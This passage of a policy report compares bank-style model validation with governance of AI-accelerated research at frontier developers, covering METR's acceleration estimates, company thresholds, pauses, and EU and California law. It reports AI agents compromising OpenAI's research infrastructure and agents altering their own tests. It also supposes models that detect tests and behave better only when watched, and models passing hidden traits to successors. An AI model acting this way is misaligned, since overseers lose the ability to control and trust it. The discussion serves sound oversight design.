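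METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that Anthropic calculates from many benchmarks. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

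METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before, this would mean that without AI it would be improving them 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that the acceleration was not caused by faster growth in training compute, the number of calculations used in training.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) went further than METR, reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's figure applies to well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how closely performance on them reflects wider abilities. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers at Anthropic saw early signs that this might change.

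#### Why the cycle is still open

At these companies, people still decide what to train, supervise the agents and choose when to release a model, so a new frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) waits for approval. The companies also release models far less often than a weekly pipeline does, so reviewers can spend weeks on each.

The automation is in the work that leads up to the decision to approve a successor. If agents carry out 10,000 tasks to build the model and people check 2% of them, the executive who signs it off is approving a model that depends on 9,800 unreviewed tasks. The approval doesn't mean that anyone has examined how the model was built.

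### Company thresholds, waits and pauses

Large AI developers publish safety policies that list the AI abilities that require stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which the company meets if it observes or expects such acceleration.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this public report with the private version, which METR also read. The private version estimated a factor just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

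In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra went further in a November post, writing that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

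On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, rather than anything it had observed in current models.

A bank that makes a material change has to apply to its supervisor, whereas Anthropic's threshold comes from its own policy, so the company itself judges whether it has met the threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a higher threshold and a stricter consequence. If AI brings about a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

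#### Delaying a training run

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the large first stage of training, for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment (how reliably a model pursues the aims its developers intend) before starting. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the relevant passage of the announcement, which does not mention the threshold.

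In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. One likely reason the effect is so small is that smaller-scale research continues during the delay, so Anthropic will probably start the delayed run with better methods. A delay that gives people time to fix security may still be worthwhile, but its length is a poor measure of how much it slows progress.

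Amodei (2026) also announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable models. If a company following this rule produced a new frontier model every 70 days, its capabilities researchers would use the previous model for a fifth of the time.

#### OpenAI's pause and its monitoring

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training after finding that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, Help Net Security reports. Some work soon resumed under tighter security, but reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks, stayed paused for two weeks on the newest models meant for release.

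At the time, OpenAI did not monitor its reinforcement learning runs for misbehaviour. By October, for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra, it was monitoring every such run and every evaluation. This monitoring can show that a model is learning to cheat early enough for developers to stop the run and correct the reward, whereas a gate tests only the finished model.

### When the law treats a changed model as new

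The law specifies which changes a bank needs permission to make. The EU and California also have rules for changed AI models, but these mostly require documentation and risk assessments, and none requires a developer to wait for approval.

| Rule | Change that counts | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, for a company that modifies someone else's model | Modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute | Take on the duties of a model provider |
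| EU code of practice, for a developer's own riskiest models | Change that materially undermines the earlier case for the model's safety | Reassess the risks and update the report to the EU's AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | New frontier model, or a substantially modified one | Publish a transparency report by the time of release |

#### The EU's compute test

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 cover general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A company that further trains another developer's model becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 1 × 10²⁵. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If the company can't find out the original figure for a model the Act classes as posing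 systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵.

Compute is easy to count, but it is a poor guide to how a model's behaviour has changed. A company could remove a model's safety training with a thousandth of the original compute, far below the limit. The EU's test for modifiers uses only compute, while the lender's rule uses several criteria.

The guidelines treat the original developer differently. Anything it does to a model after the large pretraining run is part of the same model's life cycle, even after release. A developer could therefore apply reinforcement learning every week for a year and still legally have one model, while a new pretraining run would produce a new one. This applies whether people or agents do the work.

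#### The code of practice

The code of practice, which developers may sign to show that they comply with the Act, covers some of those later changes. A signatory must update its report on a systemic-risk model when it has reason to think its earlier justification no longer holds, for instance because further training or new tools have made the model more capable. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the changed version. It must also generally update the reports on its most capable models every six months.

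The code also has a counterpart to the lender's reference model. Once a model has had the full assessment, the developer can use it as a "safe reference model" for others. A new model that scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and gives no other cause for concern, gets a lighter assessment and needs no outside evaluators. This exemption helps with small or weaker variants. A successor that AI has helped to make more capable would normally not qualify, and the developer would have to assess it in full.

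#### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. Banking regulators also let firms write many of their own criteria, but a supervisor can then challenge the result.

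Models used only inside a company are harder for the law to cover, although those are the ones that help build successors. Under SB 53, deploying a model means making it available to others, so a developer can use a new model for research without publishing a transparency report. The law partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use and send summaries to the state's emergency office, by default every three months. At the pace METR estimated, a developer could make as much progress between two summaries as it used to make in six months.

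### Applying financial practice to frontier models

#### Materiality thresholds

Comparing with a fixed reference also suits automated retraining pipelines. METR measured progress against a period that ended in October 2025. If it had compared each quarter with the previous one, a doubling of speed over a year would have appeared as four increases of about 19%, and perhaps none would have triggered an alarm.

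Another useful practice comes from the EU's rule for credit-risk models, which requires a bank that is unsure how to classify a change to choose the strictest class that might apply. By that standard, Anthropic's August estimate, which was just under two but plausibly over it, would have counted as two, and the company would have declared the threshold met about three months earlier.

Finding a measure reliable enough to set a threshold on is much harder. A bank can measure its risk-weighted exposures, and it eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. A general-purpose model has no single outcome to test against, so developers combine many benchmarks, and the result depends on how they combine them. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative methods. If the threshold were two, a developer could choose a method that put the estimate above or below it.

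Benchmarks also become less useful as models approach the top scores. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that research-related abilities are becoming harder to measure. Models had already reached the top of many of Anthropic's tests by the time of its February 2026 risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that Anthropic's conclusion about capabilities then rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if Anthropic had picked those 16 at random and all had given the same answer, up to about 17% of its staff could have disagreed.

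The scope of a general-purpose model is also hard to define, because people find new uses for it every day. The lender can list one use for its model, and a medical-device maker can list the patients its software is for, so both can recognise a new use. The EU code addresses the problem by listing harms instead of uses: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A validator can test for these specific harms, though a new kind of harm could be missing from the list.

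#### Independent validation

METR's work at Anthropic resembled bank validation in several ways. Its staff were competent, did not build the models and took no payment from Anthropic, although they used its models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

METR had less influence than a bank's validators should have. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published assessment. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, though it has proposed that developers publish this division. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future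 access to companies.

A review can be useful even if its findings are secret. Bank supervisors keep most of their findings about a bank's models confidential, but the ECB, for example, can demand the bank's data and reject a model, so the public can rely on its powers without seeing the evidence. METR could only publish its findings, and Anthropic had redacted much of what METR might have published. Mowshowitz backs a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A government examiner with access to the unredacted report could check METR's reasoning without revealing anything to competitors.

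The company has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outside staff who have much the same access as its own risk teams. Their job is to verify safety practices and report incidents. This should work better than an 11-week visit when the system changes quickly, provided the evaluators can stay on after an unwelcome finding.

A language model may notice that a situation looks like a test and behave better than usual. Validators of the lender's credit model don't face this problem, because that model can't tell a stored loan from a live application. Suppose a language model would take a forbidden shortcut in 20% of real tasks, but recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. It will then misbehave in only 2% of tests, and a validator who runs 50 independent tests has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Running more tests helps a little. Reviewing records of the model's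 real work would help more, because there was no test to recognise.

#### Limits outside the system's reach

The separation that protects the lender's gate should be even more useful to an AI developer, since agents have already altered their own tests in experiments. A developer can keep release keys, computing budgets and access rights in accounts that no agent can write to, and these limits don't require the developer to understand the model. But agents may also write the software that enforces the limits. OpenAI's shutdown in July shows why the limits have to sit outside the infrastructure that agents use, because a stop switch inside the research systems may not work if agents have compromised those systems.

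A broker's hard block is simple because every order has a price and a quantity. A language model's answer has no comparable measure. Ten lines of code might fix a website or disable a security control, and a limit on length would treat both alike. Developers can automatically limit the resources a model uses, but they need judgement, or another model, to limit what it produces.

Amodei proposes a hard legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Lawmakers would have to choose how to measure speed. If the limit were a factor of two on the index METR used, the estimate of 1.9 would comply, but its confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 would range from clear compliance to a serious breach. A limit on something countable, such as the computing power agents may use for unsupervised research, would be easier to enforce but would track the speed of progress less closely.

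#### Benefits withheld until review

Under the ECB's 98% floor, a bank can't take most of the capital saving from a changed model until inspectors have looked at it. For an AI developer, much of the early benefit of a new model is faster research. Anthropic's 14-day wait delays this benefit and so weakens the motive for rushing a doubtful model into use.

Unlike the ECB's floor, the wait has a fixed length, so the benefit begins after 14 days even if a review is unfinished. A rule closer to the ECB's would limit a new model to, say, 2% of the company's research computing until embedded evaluators had reported. Under that limit, researchers could try out the model, and the company would have a reason to help the evaluators finish.

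The ECB's floor also applies to every bank that uses the policy, so accepting it doesn't put any bank at a disadvantage to its rivals, but Anthropic's wait applies only to Anthropic. Amodei notes that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay would put a developer that took it alone at a significant disadvantage. This is why he wants legislation.

#### Fallback models

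An AI developer can keep its previous model available so that customers can go back to it if the new one causes problems. The instructions and tools used with the previous model have to be restored too.

The effects of a faulty language model can remain after its developer withdraws it, and they are harder to trace than those of a faulty credit model, where a lender can list the loans it approved. The language model may have written training code, designed tests and produced data for its successor, and it may have passed on traits that nobody can see through that data. If the developer finds the fault after six months, it may have to distrust the next model as well. It would then have to fall back on the last model built before the faulty one began to help, which could be two generations old.

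Developers can reduce this problem by recording which model wrote each piece of code and each batch of data, as the lender records the model behind each decision. They could then rebuild the suspect parts with an older model or by hand. Rebuilding would take longer the more of the research a model has led, and at some point starting the successor over may be cheaper.

### Whether bank-style governance suits frontier AI

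People who disagree about this are partly discussing different systems. Harker, who thinks examiners already have a good template for AI, was writing about banks. The American agencies were more cautious and left generative AI out of their 2026 guidance. Even the critic in American Banker accepted that the older guidance suited language models badly.

Among those who write about frontier developers, Amodei comes closest to a banking approach, although he does not present it that way. He wants the speed limit and a slower pace in general, and he also wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators. He thinks careful choices can make the risks very small, and that stopping development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable.

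In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls this the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, which holds that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job properly. He objects that Amodei asserts the theory without arguing for it. Lifland shares some of these doubts. His group thinks that nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter, so Lifland wants an early pause followed by an attempt at an international agreement.

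Bank validation assumes that a competent reviewer can recognise a good model. That holds for credit risk, because reviewers can eventually compare a model's predictions with actual defaults. If Amodei is right that AI developers mainly need care and time, independent reviewers can check that they have taken both. But if Lifland is right, a reviewer could confirm that a developer had followed every procedure and still not know whether its model was safe. Much of what to do first is the same under both views, since even an early pause would need outsiders who could verify that the companies had stopped.
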